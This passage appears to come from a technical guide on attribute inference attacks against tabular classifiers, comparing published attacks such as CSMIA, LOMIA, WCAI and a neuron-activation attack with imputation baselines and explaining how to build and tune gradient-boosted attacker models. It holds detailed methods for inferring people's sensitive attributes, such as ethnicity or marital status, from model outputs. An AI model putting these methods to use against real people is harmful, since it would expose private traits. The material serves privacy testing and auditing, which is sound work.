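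Jayaraman and Evans simplified the Yeom attack by dropping the threshold. Their confidence-based attack (CAI) guesses the *t* with the highest *V*(*t*). A weighted version (WCAI) guesses the *t* with the highest

P(*t* | *v*) × *V*(*t*)

where an imputer supplies the first factor. This is the same Bayes' rule calculation as in the earlier example of the ward manager.

Mehnaz and colleagues proposed the confidence score-based model inversion attack (CSMIA), which depends on how many candidate values make the model predict the true class:

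- If exactly one does, the attacker guesses that value.
- If several do, the attacker guesses the one with the highest confidence.
- If none does, the attacker guesses the value for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

CSMIA and CAI are the same attack when the target model has two classes. The confidence in the wrong class is then one minus the confidence in the true class, so all three CSMIA cases pick the *t* with the highest *V*(*t*), as CAI does. Their guesses can differ when there are three or more classes.

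Mehnaz and colleagues also devised a label-only attack, LOMIA. The attacker queries the model about many people and keeps the records for which exactly one value of the sensitive attribute makes the model predict the true class. The attacker assumes this value is the real one, trains an attacker model to predict it from the known columns and the true class, and then applies that model to everybody. The attack requires the known columns and true classes of many people, but no auxiliary data, because it doesn't use records containing the real sensitive value. Against a decision tree trained on 35,222 Adult records, 9,263 records qualified, and the assumed marital status was correct for 78% of them.

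### One record under two rules

The attacker knows that the ward manager from the earlier example earns under $90,000. The table repeats the made-up figures for her, but now gives the confidence for her true class.

| Marital status tried | Share among similar people | Predicted class | Confidence in "under" | Share × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 60% | over | 0.42 | 0.252 |
| Divorced | 15% | under | 0.63 | 0.095 |
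| Never married | 25% | under | 0.69 | 0.173 |

Under CSMIA, the model predicts her true class with both "divorced" and "never married", so the attacker guesses "never married", which has the higher confidence. Under WCAI, the attacker compares the values in the last column and guesses "married".

They disagree because CSMIA ignores the second column, which amounts to assuming that all three statuses are equally common. "Married" starts out 2.4 times as likely as "never married" (60% against 25%). The model's confidence is only 1.6 times as high for "never married" as for "married" (0.69 against 0.42), too little to offset this.

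Both guesses are wrong, since she is divorced. But if the model's confidence scores are accurate, WCAI's guess of "married" would be right for 49% of people who share her income class and the values in her known columns, and "never married" would be right for 33%.

### Mehnaz and colleagues' results

Mehnaz and colleagues tested their attacks on three datasets. They merged marital status in the Adult dataset into two values, married and single. The General Social Survey (GSS) model predicts how happy someone's marriage is. Its sensitive attribute is whether the person watched an X-rated film in the past year, and 19.8% had. The third dataset, a FiveThirtyEight survey of 553 people, is used to predict how they like their steak cooked, and the sensitive attribute is age group. They removed incomplete records from this survey, which left 331. The table shows the share of correct guesses when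 the target model was a decision tree.

| Dataset and attribute | Most common value | Fredrikson attack | CSMIA | LOMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marital status | 52.0% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| GSS, X-rated films | 80.2% | 77.7% | 61.3% | 48.2% |
| FiveThirtyEight, age group | 28.1% | 28.1% | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Mehnaz and colleagues concluded that releasing the Adult models would give an attacker a significant advantage. However, they compared their attacks only with random guessing and with always guessing the most common value, not with imputation.

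Their own counts suggest that the Adult models added almost nothing to what an attacker could infer from income alone. Against a neural network trained on the same data, LOMIA labelled 8,773 people as married, exactly the number who earned over $50,000, and its attacker model relied only on the income column. LOMIA had therefore learned to guess "married" for high earners and "single" for everyone else. Anyone who knows people's incomes could apply this rule without the model and be right 70.1% of the time. Against the decision tree, CSMIA departed from the rule for only 325 of 35,222 people and got 63 more right than the rule did.

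LOMIA depends almost entirely on income, which also explains why its performance hardly changed when Mehnaz and colleagues hid up to nine other columns from the attacker. They took this as a sign that the attack is practical. CSMIA also worked with one or two columns missing, but only by trying every combination of their values. With occupation and capital gains both missing, the number of queries rose from about 70,000 to 118 million.

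The attacks on Adult worked as well on 10,000 people outside the training data as on people in it. They therefore did not depend on memorisation, even though CSMIA was designed to exploit it.

The steak survey is the most likely case of memorisation. The tree correctly predicted the steak preference of 96% of the people it was trained on, which is hard to explain by a general link between their answers and their taste in steak. For 75 people, only one age group made the tree give the right answer, and it was the person's true age group in 72 of those cases. Mehnaz and colleagues thought the dataset was too small to split, so there are no non-members to compare against to confirm memorisation. A tester who finds a model that fits its training data this closely should look separately at the records where only one value gives the right answer, because an average over all records would hide them.

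### The 2022 comparison with imputation

Jayaraman and Evans added the missing baseline, an imputer that used only the known columns. They compared the attacks with it on neural networks trained on 50,000 records each from Census19 and Texas-100X. Mehnaz and colleagues had not released their code, so Jayaraman and Evans wrote their own version of CSMIA and checked that it performed about as well as the original. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

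| Method | Census19, gender | Census19, race | Texas-100X, gender | Texas-100X, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Imputation | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Yeom attack | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| CAI | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| WCAI | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| CSMIA | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The Yeom attack, CAI and CSMIA did no better than guessing the most common value, except on Census19 gender. Only WCAI did about as well as imputation on all four tests. CAI and CSMIA scored the same on Census19, as they should for a two-class model, but differently on Texas-100X, which has 100 classes.

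Imputation outperformed the Yeom attack, CAI and CSMIA in three of the four tests. On Census19 gender, CAI and CSMIA beat imputation by four points, although Jayaraman and Evans write that imputation outperforms all three attacks. WCAI beat imputation in every test, by between one and five points. The standard deviations were below 0.01, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be noise.

These gaps don't show that the model leaked anything, because the attacks had the true class, which the imputer lacked. Jayaraman and Evans treat WCAI and imputation as roughly equal and conclude that the black-box attacks pose little risk beyond imputation in these settings.

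### Why ignoring the prior fails on rare values

The worst result in the table is on race, where CAI and CSMIA were right 6% of the time. Picking one of the seven race categories at random would be right 14% of the time.

An attacker who ignores how common each value is will guess rare values far too often. Suppose 60 people in 1,000 have a rare value, and guessing from the model's confidence is right for 70% of people in each group. The attacker correctly flags 42 of the 60 but wrongly flags 282 of the other 940. Only 13% of the people flagged have the rare value, and overall accuracy is 70%, whereas always guessing the common value would be 94% accurate. The GSS results follow this pattern. Of the people CSMIA flagged as having watched an X-rated film, 25% had done so, only slightly more than the 20% expected from picking people at random.

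This doesn't explain why the attacks did worse than random on race. One possible reason is that the model was trained on few people from the smaller groups, so its outputs for them are more erratic. An attacker who always takes the highest of seven scores will then tend to pick one of those groups, whatever the person's race.

WCAI avoids this by including the prior, but the prior can then drown out the model. WCAI picks a rare value over a common one only when

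*V*(rare) / *V*(common) > P(common | *v*) / P(rare | *v*)

Confidence can't exceed 1, so if the model gives the true class a confidence of 0.5 with the common value filled in, the left side can't exceed 2. The model therefore can't change the guess for anyone whose known columns make the common value more than twice as likely as the alternative. In Census19, the most common race is 13 times as common as "Asian", so WCAI will rarely guess "Asian" unless the known columns already make it likely. As expected, WCAI's accuracy stays close to the imputer's.

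Jayaraman and Evans also measured what share of each attack's 100 top-ranked candidates had the sensitive value (PPV). Ranking by the model's confidence alone found 28 Hispanic patients in Texas-100X, the same as picking at random, and five Asian people in Census19, where random picks would find six. The Texas-100X model had overfitted, with 61% accuracy on its training data and 46% on new data, but this attack did not benefit from that.

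WCAI multiplies the model's confidence by the imputer's estimate. When the attacker had 5,000 auxiliary records, it found 58 Hispanic patients, while imputation alone found 62. Jayaraman and Evans also trained a decision tree to combine the two numbers, and the trained tree made almost no use of the model's confidence. With 500 auxiliary records, WCAI found 47 patients and imputation found 39. So the model's confidence can help an attacker who has little data, although in most tests with scarce data the gain was within the margin of error.

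### The 2026 results

CSMIA and LOMIA appear to beat imputation in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026), a more recent paper by some of the researchers who developed the attacks. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues ran them on undefended neural networks before testing a defence called VESL. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses.

| Dataset and attribute | Imputation | CSMIA | LOMIA |
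|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, marital status | 65.8 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Adult, marital status | 66.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Texas-100X, sex | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 |

LOMIA did better on all three datasets, by four points on Census19. But for Census19 and Texas-100X, the researchers drew 50,000 records from each so that the attribute and the label had a correlation of magnitude 0.4, which they chose because both attacks do well at it. They also made the two values of the attribute equally common and balanced the two classes of the label.

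That sampling largely determines the result. When a yes-or-no attribute and a yes-or-no label are both evenly split and have a correlation of size *c*, guessing the attribute from the label alone is right (1 + *c*)/2 of the time, or 70% for *c* = 0.4. An attacker who knew people's income class and guessed their marital status from it, without querying the model, would have matched LOMIA's 69.8% on Census19 and beaten CSMIA's 66.4%.

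The imputer did worse than this simple rule because of its auxiliary data. Kabir and colleagues used what they call practical imputation, in which the auxiliary records come from a different distribution than the training data. An imputer that learns from records with a weaker link between income and marriage will give income too little weight.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) built 19 training sets from each of Census19 and Texas-100X, with correlations from zero to 0.9 in magnitude. CSMIA and LOMIA became steadily more accurate as the correlation rose above about 0.2 on Census19 and 0.3 on Texas-100X. Imputation did not, because its auxiliary data kept the original distribution. Their explanation is that a model trained on data in which most high earners are married becomes more confident in "high income" when the attacker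 fills in "married". The attacks detect this difference in confidence, which grows with the correlation.

Kabir and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a real attacker seldom has auxiliary data that matches the training data. CSMIA and LOMIA need no auxiliary data. To an attacker without matching data, the model reveals which attribute value goes with which class. This adds little when the attribute is marital status and the class is income, since most people could guess the link, but it could matter a lot if the model revealed an unpublished link between a genetic marker and a drug dose. To check how much an attack has found, a tester can score the best rule that predicts the attribute from the true class alone. If CSMIA or LOMIA can't beat that rule, it has found at most one correlation.

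Two other results from 2026 are closer to those of 2022. On Census19, WCAI scored 64.4% and imputation 64.1%. When the attribute was race, in four categories, CSMIA was right 51% of the time, imputation 68% and LOMIA 72%. But LOMIA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 41% over the four categories, compared with 47% for imputation. LOMIA probably did well on the most common race and poorly on the others, since its accuracy was high but its average F1 was low.

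### Why hiding confidence scores isn't enough

One defence is to round the confidence scores or return only the predicted class. This blocks CAI and WCAI, which need the scores, and limits CSMIA to cases where only one value reproduces the true class. It does not affect LOMIA, which never uses scores. Mehnaz and colleagues describe LOMIA as the first label-only attack of this kind. In their description, however, the 2015 Fredrikson attack also needs only predicted labels, the confusion matrix and the frequencies of the values.

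LOMIA can work without scores because some people are close to the model's decision boundary. For them, changing "single" to "married" is enough to change the predicted class, and the direction of the change shows which status the model associates with high income. The attacker model then applies that pattern to everyone else, including people whose predicted class never changes.

Labels can even work better than confidence scores. In the 2026 tests, LOMIA beat CSMIA on all three datasets. CSMIA infers each person's attribute separately, so a small irregularity in the model's confidence can change a guess. LOMIA learns from thousands of people, so these irregularities tend to average out. When Kabir and colleagues added a layer to their networks, CSMIA's accuracy fell from 67% to 64% on Census19 and from 66% to 61% on Texas-100X, while LOMIA's changed by less than a percentage point. They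 attribute CSMIA's drop to overfitting, which made the deeper network's confidence less consistent between similar people.

Before relying on hiding the model's scores as a defense, an owner can change the sensitive value in every training record and count how often the predicted class changes. The class changed for at least 26% of records with the decision tree trained on Adult and at least 7% with the neural network trained on GSS. If it never changes, an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing by trying different values.

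## Training a gradient-boosted attacker on model outputs

CSMIA and WCAI apply a fixed rule to the target model's outputs, but an attacker with auxiliary data can learn a rule instead. The attacker queries the target model about people whose sensitive attribute is already known, trains an attacker model to predict that attribute from the outputs and the other known columns, and then runs the attacker model on the people whose attribute is unknown.

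As Samuelson notes, training the attack model is ordinary supervised learning once the attacker has matched outputs with sensitive values. An attacker who can query the model gets these matches by running their own complete records through it, but one who only has a leaked log of outputs also needs an identifier that links each output to someone in the auxiliary data.

### Separating the data

The tester starts by dividing the records into three sets that don't overlap. The tester trains the target model on the target set and the attacker model on the attacker set, which stands in for the auxiliary data. The third set is used to test the attack on non-members, and a sample from the target set is used to test it on members. The tester withholds the sensitive attribute of everyone in both test samples from the attacker model.

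In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) split 30,940 census records into 24,752 for the target model, 4,950 for the attacker and 1,238 for the test. The attacker's records and the test records were not in the target's training data, so the results cover non-members only.

The same split left only 247 test records from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida with 6,172 records. With a test set that small, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

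### Building the attacker's inputs

The attacker model gets the known columns, the person's true class if a real attacker would know it, and the target model's output for each candidate value of the sensitive attribute. For the ward manager, the made-up outputs are:

| Marital status tried | Confidence in "over $90,000" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Divorced | 0.37 | −0.53 |
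| Never married | 0.31 | −0.80 |

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, where small differences can matter. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the logit, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70.

Some target models return only probabilities. For this reason, *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) used the probabilities directly when the target was a set of boosted trees. A tester can also convert them to logits with the logit formula, after raising any 0 slightly and lowering any 1 slightly, because their logits are infinite.

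The attacker model's inputs should also include the differences between the logits. For the ward manager, "married" minus "divorced" is 0.85 and "married" minus "never married" is 1.12. A decision tree compares one column with a fixed number at each branch, so it would need many branches to approximate a rule like "the first logit is at least 0.8 higher than the second". It needs only one if the difference is its own column.

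If the attacker has seen the model's real output for the person, the tester should add the gaps between that output and the output for each candidate as features. The model's real output for the ward manager was 0.37, so her gaps are 0.21 for "married", zero for "divorced" and 0.06 for "never married". One branch that tests for a gap of zero is enough to reveal that she is divorced.

A tester can give the attacker an unintended advantage by running the test records through the target model with the real sensitive values filled in and passing on the outputs. The result then applies to an attacker who has seen each person's own output, not to one who can only query the model.

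If the target model doesn't take the sensitive attribute as an input, one query per person is enough and the differences can be left out.

### How gradient boosting works

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. For a yes-or-no attribute, the sum *F* is a logit, and the attacker model's probability that a person has the attribute is

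*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*))

The attacker is trained to minimise the log loss, which is −ln *p* for a person who has the attribute and −ln(1 − *p*) for a person who doesn't, where *p* is the predicted probability that the person has it. Confident mistakes produce a large loss. A predicted probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the person has the attribute and 4.6 if they don't.

Let *s* be 1 for people who have the attribute and 0 for everyone else. The slope of the log loss with respect to *F* is *p* − *s*. Its negative, *s* − *p*, is the residual, or how far the prediction falls short of the truth. Each new tree sorts people into leaves so that those in the same leaf have similar residuals. The algorithm then computes a value for each leaf:

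leaf value = Σ(*s* − *p*) / Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

The denominator measures how fast the slope changes as *F* changes, which tells the algorithm how large a step to take.

Suppose six people land in one leaf, five of them have the attribute, and the attacker model currently gives each a probability of 0.5. Five residuals are 0.5 and one is −0.5, so their sum is 2.0. Each person adds 0.25 to the denominator, for a total of 1.5. The leaf value is 2.0/1.5, or about 1.33.

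Adding all of that to *F* would raise the probability to 0.79 in one step, but the algorithm first multiplies the leaf value by a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, *F* rises from 0 to 0.133 and the probability from 0.5 to about 0.53. The average log loss in the leaf falls from 0.693 to 0.651. If the same six people share a leaf in the next tree, the new leaf value is 1.21 and their probability rises to 0.56. Small steps limit each tree's influence, so a grouping that arose by chance distorts the predictions less.

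To choose a branch, the algorithm scores each possible leaf by

(Σ(*s* − *p*))² / Σ*p*(1 − *p*)

and picks the branch that increases the total score the most. Suppose 12 people all start at 0.5 and six have the attribute. A branch on one of the logit differences puts five of the six on one side and one on the other, with six people on each side. Each leaf scores 2.67, for a total of 5.33. A branch on age that leaves three people with the attribute on each side scores zero, so the algorithm chooses the logit difference.

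XGBoost, a popular implementation, adds 1 to the denominator of the leaf value by default, which reduces the value in the six-person example from 1.33 to 0.8. This has the most effect on small leaves, where the evidence is weakest. If the attribute has more than two values, implementations usually grow one tree per value in each round.

### Choosing the attacker model

Trees suit this attack because they can use inputs of different types and scales, such as age, occupation and the logits, without rescaling. They also handle thresholds and combinations easily. If high confidence in "over $90,000" suggests marriage only for people under 30, a tree can express that with two splits.

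*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) cites evidence that tree-based models outperform deep learning on tabular data. That evidence is several years old and is about ordinary prediction, so it doesn't show that boosted trees make the best attacker. A tester should try at least one alternative on the same inputs.

Logistic regression is often the better choice when the attacker has few auxiliary records. It also has a close connection to WCAI. For a yes-or-no attribute, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

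ln(odds after seeing the model) = ln(imputed odds) + ln *V*(yes) − ln *V*(no)

where *V* is the target model's confidence in the true class. WCAI adds the imputation term and the model's term with equal weight. Logistic regression on the same two terms learns the weights from the auxiliary data, so it can discount a target model that is overconfident. It has only three numbers to estimate, while boosted trees may have thousands of leaf values.

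A neural network makes more sense as the attacker when the target model outputs many scores. On Texas-100X, with 100 classes and two candidate values, the attacker gets 200 confidence scores per person. If each carries a little information, a network can combine them in one weighted sum, whereas a tree has to use them one branch at a time. Tian and colleagues note that membership attacks usually use deep learning for the attacker model. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses a neural network to infer sensitive attributes, although its attacker works from explanations of the model's predictions.

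An attacker who sees only a two-class label doesn't need machine learning. As Aalmoes and colleagues point out, there are only four possible rules for inferring a yes-or-no attribute from the label: always answer yes, always answer no, copy the label or reverse it. The attacker can try all four on the auxiliary data and keep the best.

### Tuning and scoring

The number of trees, their depth, the learning rate and the minimum leaf size matter most when tuning boosted trees. The tester chooses these settings by cross-validation within the attacker set, repeatedly training on part of the set and checking on the rest, with a different part held out each time. For a rare attribute, log loss or AUC is a better metric for choosing them than accuracy.

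Some attackers use an imputer's score as an input instead of the raw columns. The imputer should then score each auxiliary record without having trained on it. Otherwise its scores will be more accurate in the attacker model's training data than for new people, and the model will give them too much weight.

If the attack has to give yes-or-no answers, the tester also needs to tune the cutoff. To measure how much this matters, Aalmoes and colleagues removed race and sex from the target models' inputs and trained attackers on the target's score alone. The table shows the attackers' balanced accuracy on three tabular datasets. Random guessing scores 0.50. MEPS is a survey of patients' use of medical services.

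| Dataset | Attribute | Cutoff of 0.5 | Tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Census | Sex | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| MEPS | Race | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| MEPS | Sex | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The original cutoff of 0.5 worked badly on race in the Census data because 90% of the people are white, so the attacker's probability of "white" seldom fell below it. Aalmoes and colleagues instead chose the cutoff that minimised (1 − TPR)² + FPR² on the attacker's training data. TPR is the share of people with the attribute whom the attacker flags, and FPR is the share of people without the attribute whom the attacker flags.

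A new cutoff doesn't change how the attacker ranks people, so AUC and PPV among the top *k* stay the same. The improvement in the table comes from using the existing signal better. Aalmoes and colleagues used random guessing as the baseline, so the scores don't show a gain over imputation.

### Running the same attacker three times

To measure how much the target model contributes to the attack, the tester trains the attacker three times on the same records, with the same algorithm and the same amount of tuning. The first run uses only the known columns, the second adds the true class, and the third also adds the target model's outputs.

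*Truth Serum* (2022) includes a demanding version of the second run. Its baseline, a neural network with the same design as the target model, predicts a person's gender or relationship status from their other columns and class label. The baseline trained on every record in Adult except those of the 500 people under attack, while each target model trained on a random half of the dataset.

In this invented example, the attacker tries to find divorced people among 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. In each group, 15% are divorced, and the attacker flags the 500 people with the highest scores. The attacker can query the target model but has not seen anyone's real output. The table shows the PPV.

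| Attacker's inputs | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Known columns | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Known columns and true class | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Known columns, true class and model outputs | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The full attack on members gains 37 points over a random pick. The known columns account for 16 of those points, the true class for four, and the target model's outputs for the remaining 17.

For non-members, the outputs add seven points, which must come from general patterns that the attacker's own data was too small to show. The tester can check this by giving the attacker more data. If the gain shrinks, an attacker with more data would benefit less from the model.

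The outputs add ten points more for members than for non-members, which suggests memorisation. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the 17-point gain. If the flagged groups were separate samples, the standard error would be about three points for each gain and just over four for the difference between them.

The third run can also score lower than the second, because an attacker model with more inputs has more ways to overfit, and extra columns that carry little information can make it worse. *SoK* describes a similar result from Duddu and Boutet, who tested attacks on four datasets and found that giving the attacker predictions as well as explanations didn't consistently help and sometimes made the attack worse. The tester should try a smaller set of outputs, or stronger limits on the trees, before concluding that the model leaks nothing.

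### Software tools

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library, provides a class for each run of a three-run comparison. The first trains a baseline on the known columns, the second adds the true label, and the third adds the target model's predictions. In all three, the setting "gb" selects gradient boosting. The tester can instead choose a neural network, a random forest, logistic or linear regression, a single decision tree, nearest neighbours or a support vector machine, or supply a different model.

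All three classes use a neural network by default. A tester who switches only the attack to "gb" will be comparing boosted trees with a neural network, and the difference in score could come from the model type alone.

The toolbox's black-box attack assumes that the attacker has the target model's real output for each person under attack. To test an attacker who can only query the model, the tester has to compute the outputs for each candidate value and pass them to their own attacker model. According to the documentation, the true class can be used when the predictions aren't available. The attacker model then learns from predictions but attacks with true classes, so its score may reveal little about the target model's outputs.

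Another attack in the toolbox works much like the Yeom attack and needs no attacker model for the attribute.

Holistic AI's *Attribute Inference Attack* documentation describes the opposite mismatch. The attacker model trains on the known columns and true classes, then uses the target model's predictions in place of the true classes during the attack. This avoids querying the target model during training, but predictions and true classes can carry very different information about the attribute.

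The mismatch can hide a leak. Suppose that 70% of people who match the ward manager on the known columns are married, instead of 60%. About 59% of those who actually earn under $90,000 are married, so an attacker trained on true classes guesses "married" for both income classes and is right 70% of the time. But the target model predicts "over" for every married person in this group and "under" for everyone else. An attacker trained on predictions, and given them during the attack, would be right every time.

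The mismatch can also make an attack do worse than imputation. Suppose that 60% of the group is married, as in the original example, but the target model no longer takes marital status as an input. Its confidence in "over" is 0.48 for everyone in the group, so it predicts "under" for all of them. An attacker trained on true classes has learned that only 49% of people in the "under" class are married, so it guesses "not married" for the whole group and is right 40% of the time, while imputation would be right 60% of the time. A tester who sees the lower score might wrongly conclude that releasing the model is safer than releasing nothing.

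Holistic AI's source code has other pitfalls. The scoring function never queries the target model. It uses whatever labels the tester supplies for the test records, so if these are true classes, the score is only a baseline. The function returns one number, with nothing to compare it to. The default attacker is a logistic regression, but if the sensitive column contains numbers, even codes such as 0 for single and 1 for married, the function switches to linear regression and reports the mean squared error. A tester can pass in boosted trees but must also name a metric, because the code sets one only for its default attackers.

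AI-SDC's *Attribute Attack* is part of a tool for checking models before release. It tries every candidate value instead of training an attacker model. It then compares the share of vulnerable records in the training data with the share in the test data. The ratio of these shares can indicate memorisation, but it doesn't measure the gain over imputation.

### Published results

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published attribute inference scores from a gradient-boosted attacker against a tabular classifier. The reasons for using such an attacker come from general experience with tabular data and from results of related attacks.

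The closest test of a gradient-boosted attacker used a single decision tree, which Jayaraman and Evans trained to combine the imputer's score with the target model's confidence. The tree helped little on Texas-100X, but the Census19 results look better. The table shows the PPV among the 100 people each method ranked as most likely to be Asian; random picks would score 0.06. Some of the auxiliary data came from the same population as the training data, and some only from the areas with the most or fewest residents.

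| Auxiliary records | Imputation | WCAI | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, same population | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 500, same population | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 50, same population | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 500, most populous areas | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 50, most populous areas | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 500, least populous areas | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 50, least populous areas | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

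With small samples from the wrong areas, the tree beat imputation by 10 to 21 points, which is more than the variation between runs. This gain may not come from the target model, because the model's confidence on its own did no better than chance, and WCAI, which uses the same two inputs as the tree, never beat imputation in these tests.

A more likely explanation is that the tree corrected a bad imputer. The imputer was a neural network, and with data from the same population it did much worse with 500 records than with 50, so its highest scores were unreliable. A tree can learn without the target model that people with somewhat lower scores are more often Asian. That would fit with the trees making little use of the model's confidence. A tree trained on the imputer's score alone would settle the question, but Jayaraman and Evans didn't include one in their comparison.

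Mehnaz and colleagues used a decision forest as the attacker model in LOMIA. A forest trains its trees separately, so LOMIA's results on Adult show that an ensemble of trees can carry out the attack, but not whether boosting would improve it. The attacker relied almost entirely on income, so a more powerful model would have had little other information to use.

The best comparison of attacker models is in *DeSIA* (2025), which infers a person's sensitive attribute from published aggregate statistics, such as counts and averages. Logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest of 100 trees and a support vector machine all reached an AUC of about 0.75 (random guessing scores 0.5), and *DeSIA* uses logistic regression because it is fast. If the same holds when the target is a classifier, a tester would gain more from improving the attacker's inputs than from changing its algorithm. This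 is a guess, because the comparison includes neither boosted trees nor a target model's outputs.

Membership inference offers indirect evidence that boosted attackers work on tabular data. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) uses CatBoost to build both the target and the attacker as boosted trees, on data that include large US census tables. The attacker learns how confident the target model tends to be about non-members with given characteristics, then flags people as likely members when the target is unusually confident about them. One such attacker did about as well as a method that requires training many copies of the target model.

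In *MIA-EPT*, German, Samira and colleagues (2025) attacked models that generate synthetic tables, using attackers that included XGBoost and CatBoost. For each record, they used the synthetic data to predict every column from the others, and gave the prediction errors to the attacker. Their highest AUC was 0.599. The attack found 22% of members when it wrongly flagged 10% of non-members. A boosted attacker can evidently pick up a weak signal in many mixed columns, but this attack infers whether a record was in the training data, which is a different task from inferring a missing value in the record.

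### Where the test goes wrong

Tuning a gradient-boosted attacker is unreliable when there are too few auxiliary records. A sample of 50 Texas-100X records includes about 14 Hispanic patients, and five-fold cross-validation leaves about three in each fold, so tuning mostly picks up noise. Default settings can also cause trouble. LightGBM, a popular boosting library, requires at least 20 records in each leaf by default, so a tree trained on 50 records can have at most two leaves. The tester should use logistic regression with a handful of inputs, or very small trees with settings fixed in advance, and repeat the test with many different draws of 50 records, because one lucky draw can change the result.

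The attacker's training labels can be unreliable because LOMIA guesses each person's sensitive attribute. For the GSS neural network, 564 of 1,011 guesses (56%) were correct, and Mehnaz and colleagues found that their attacks on that model did little better than random guessing. When so many labels are wrong, a weak attack score may reflect the bad training data more than the safety of the target model.

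An overfitted target model can produce different outputs for members of its training set than for non-members. An attacker model trained on non-members may then learn that a logit difference of 0.8 suggests marriage, when the right threshold for members is 2. In that case, the test will understate the risk to members.

The tester can correct for this with a shadow model, which is a copy of the target model trained on half of the attacker set. The records in that half are members of the copy, so the copy's outputs on them should resemble the target's outputs on its own members. The attacker model can then train on the copy's outputs. The copy has less training data than the target and may overfit more, so the match isn't perfect. Training the attacker model on the target's members would avoid the problem, but few real attackers have complete records for those people.

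Some columns reveal the sensitive attribute without any help from the model. Adult has a "relationship" column whose values, such as "husband" and "wife", show whether most people in the dataset are married, so Mehnaz and colleagues removed it before inferring marital status. Jayaraman and Evans dropped race from Texas-100X for a similar reason when they inferred ethnicity. If such a column stays in, all three runs score close to 100% and the gain from the model is close to zero, even if the model would reveal a lot to an attacker who couldn't see that column.

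The column also has to be removed from the target model's inputs, or the attacker's queries can contain contradictory records. If the attacker fills in "never married" for someone whose record contains "husband", the model's output could be anything.

Samuelson derived some of the attacked attributes from the datasets' task labels, which are the classes that the target model predicts. A model that predicts its task well will reveal such an attribute, so a high attack score may only show that the model is accurate.

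To look for columns that give away the sensitive attribute, the tester can train a small tree on each known column by itself. If a tree predicts the attribute nearly as well as the full attacker does, its column needs a closer look. Removing a column means assuming an attacker who knows less about the person, so the tester should report which columns they removed.

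## Using activations, leaf counts, gradients and explanations

A two-class neural network may reduce hundreds of activations to one independent number, and a boosted tree model adds hundreds of leaf values into one score. An attacker with white-box access can see the activations or leaf values before the model combines them. These values may contain information about marital status that is missing from the final output.

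### The neuron attack

In 2022, Jayaraman and Evans knew of no practical attribute inference attack that used a network's internals, so they designed one. To find Hispanic patients in Texas-100X, the attacker takes five steps:

1. Set ethnicity to "Hispanic" in every auxiliary record, whatever the person's real ethnicity.
2. Run these records through the network and note the activation of each hidden neuron.
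3. Calculate the correlation between each neuron's activation and the person's real ethnicity.
4. Keep the ten neurons with the highest correlations and rescale their activations to run from 0 to 1.
5. Fill in "Hispanic" for each person under attack, run the record through the network, and average the ten activations, using the correlations as weights.

If *r* is a neuron's correlation and *a* its rescaled activation, the person's score is

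score = Σ*ra* / Σ*r*

With two neurons instead of ten, correlations of 0.39 and 0.27 and activations of 0.9 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.74. The attacker flags the people with the highest scores.

The attack would fail without the first step, which sets ethnicity to "Hispanic" in every auxiliary record. The attacker doesn't know the ethnicity of the people under attack, so has to fill in the same value for all of them. If the auxiliary records kept their real values, the attacker would pick neurons that respond to the ethnicity column, and those neurons are useless when that column always contains "Hispanic". When every record has the same value, a neuron can only separate Hispanic patients from others through their other columns, or because the network memorised particular records.

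The best neuron for Texas-100X had a correlation of 0.39, and the top ten averaged at least 0.27. Jayaraman and Evans chose ten neurons after trying 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the same two datasets, which may have slightly inflated the results.

### Results on hospital and census records

The target networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The attacker ranked 10,000 members, and the table shows the PPV among the top 100, averaged over five runs. Picking members at random would give a PPV of 0.28 for Hispanic patients in Texas-100X and 0.06 for Asian people in Census19. The last two columns combine the neuron score with the imputer's estimate, the first by multiplying them and the second with a decision tree.

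| Dataset | Auxiliary records | Imputation | Neuron attack | Product | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X | 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Texas-100X | 500 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Texas-100X | 50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Census19 | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Census19 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
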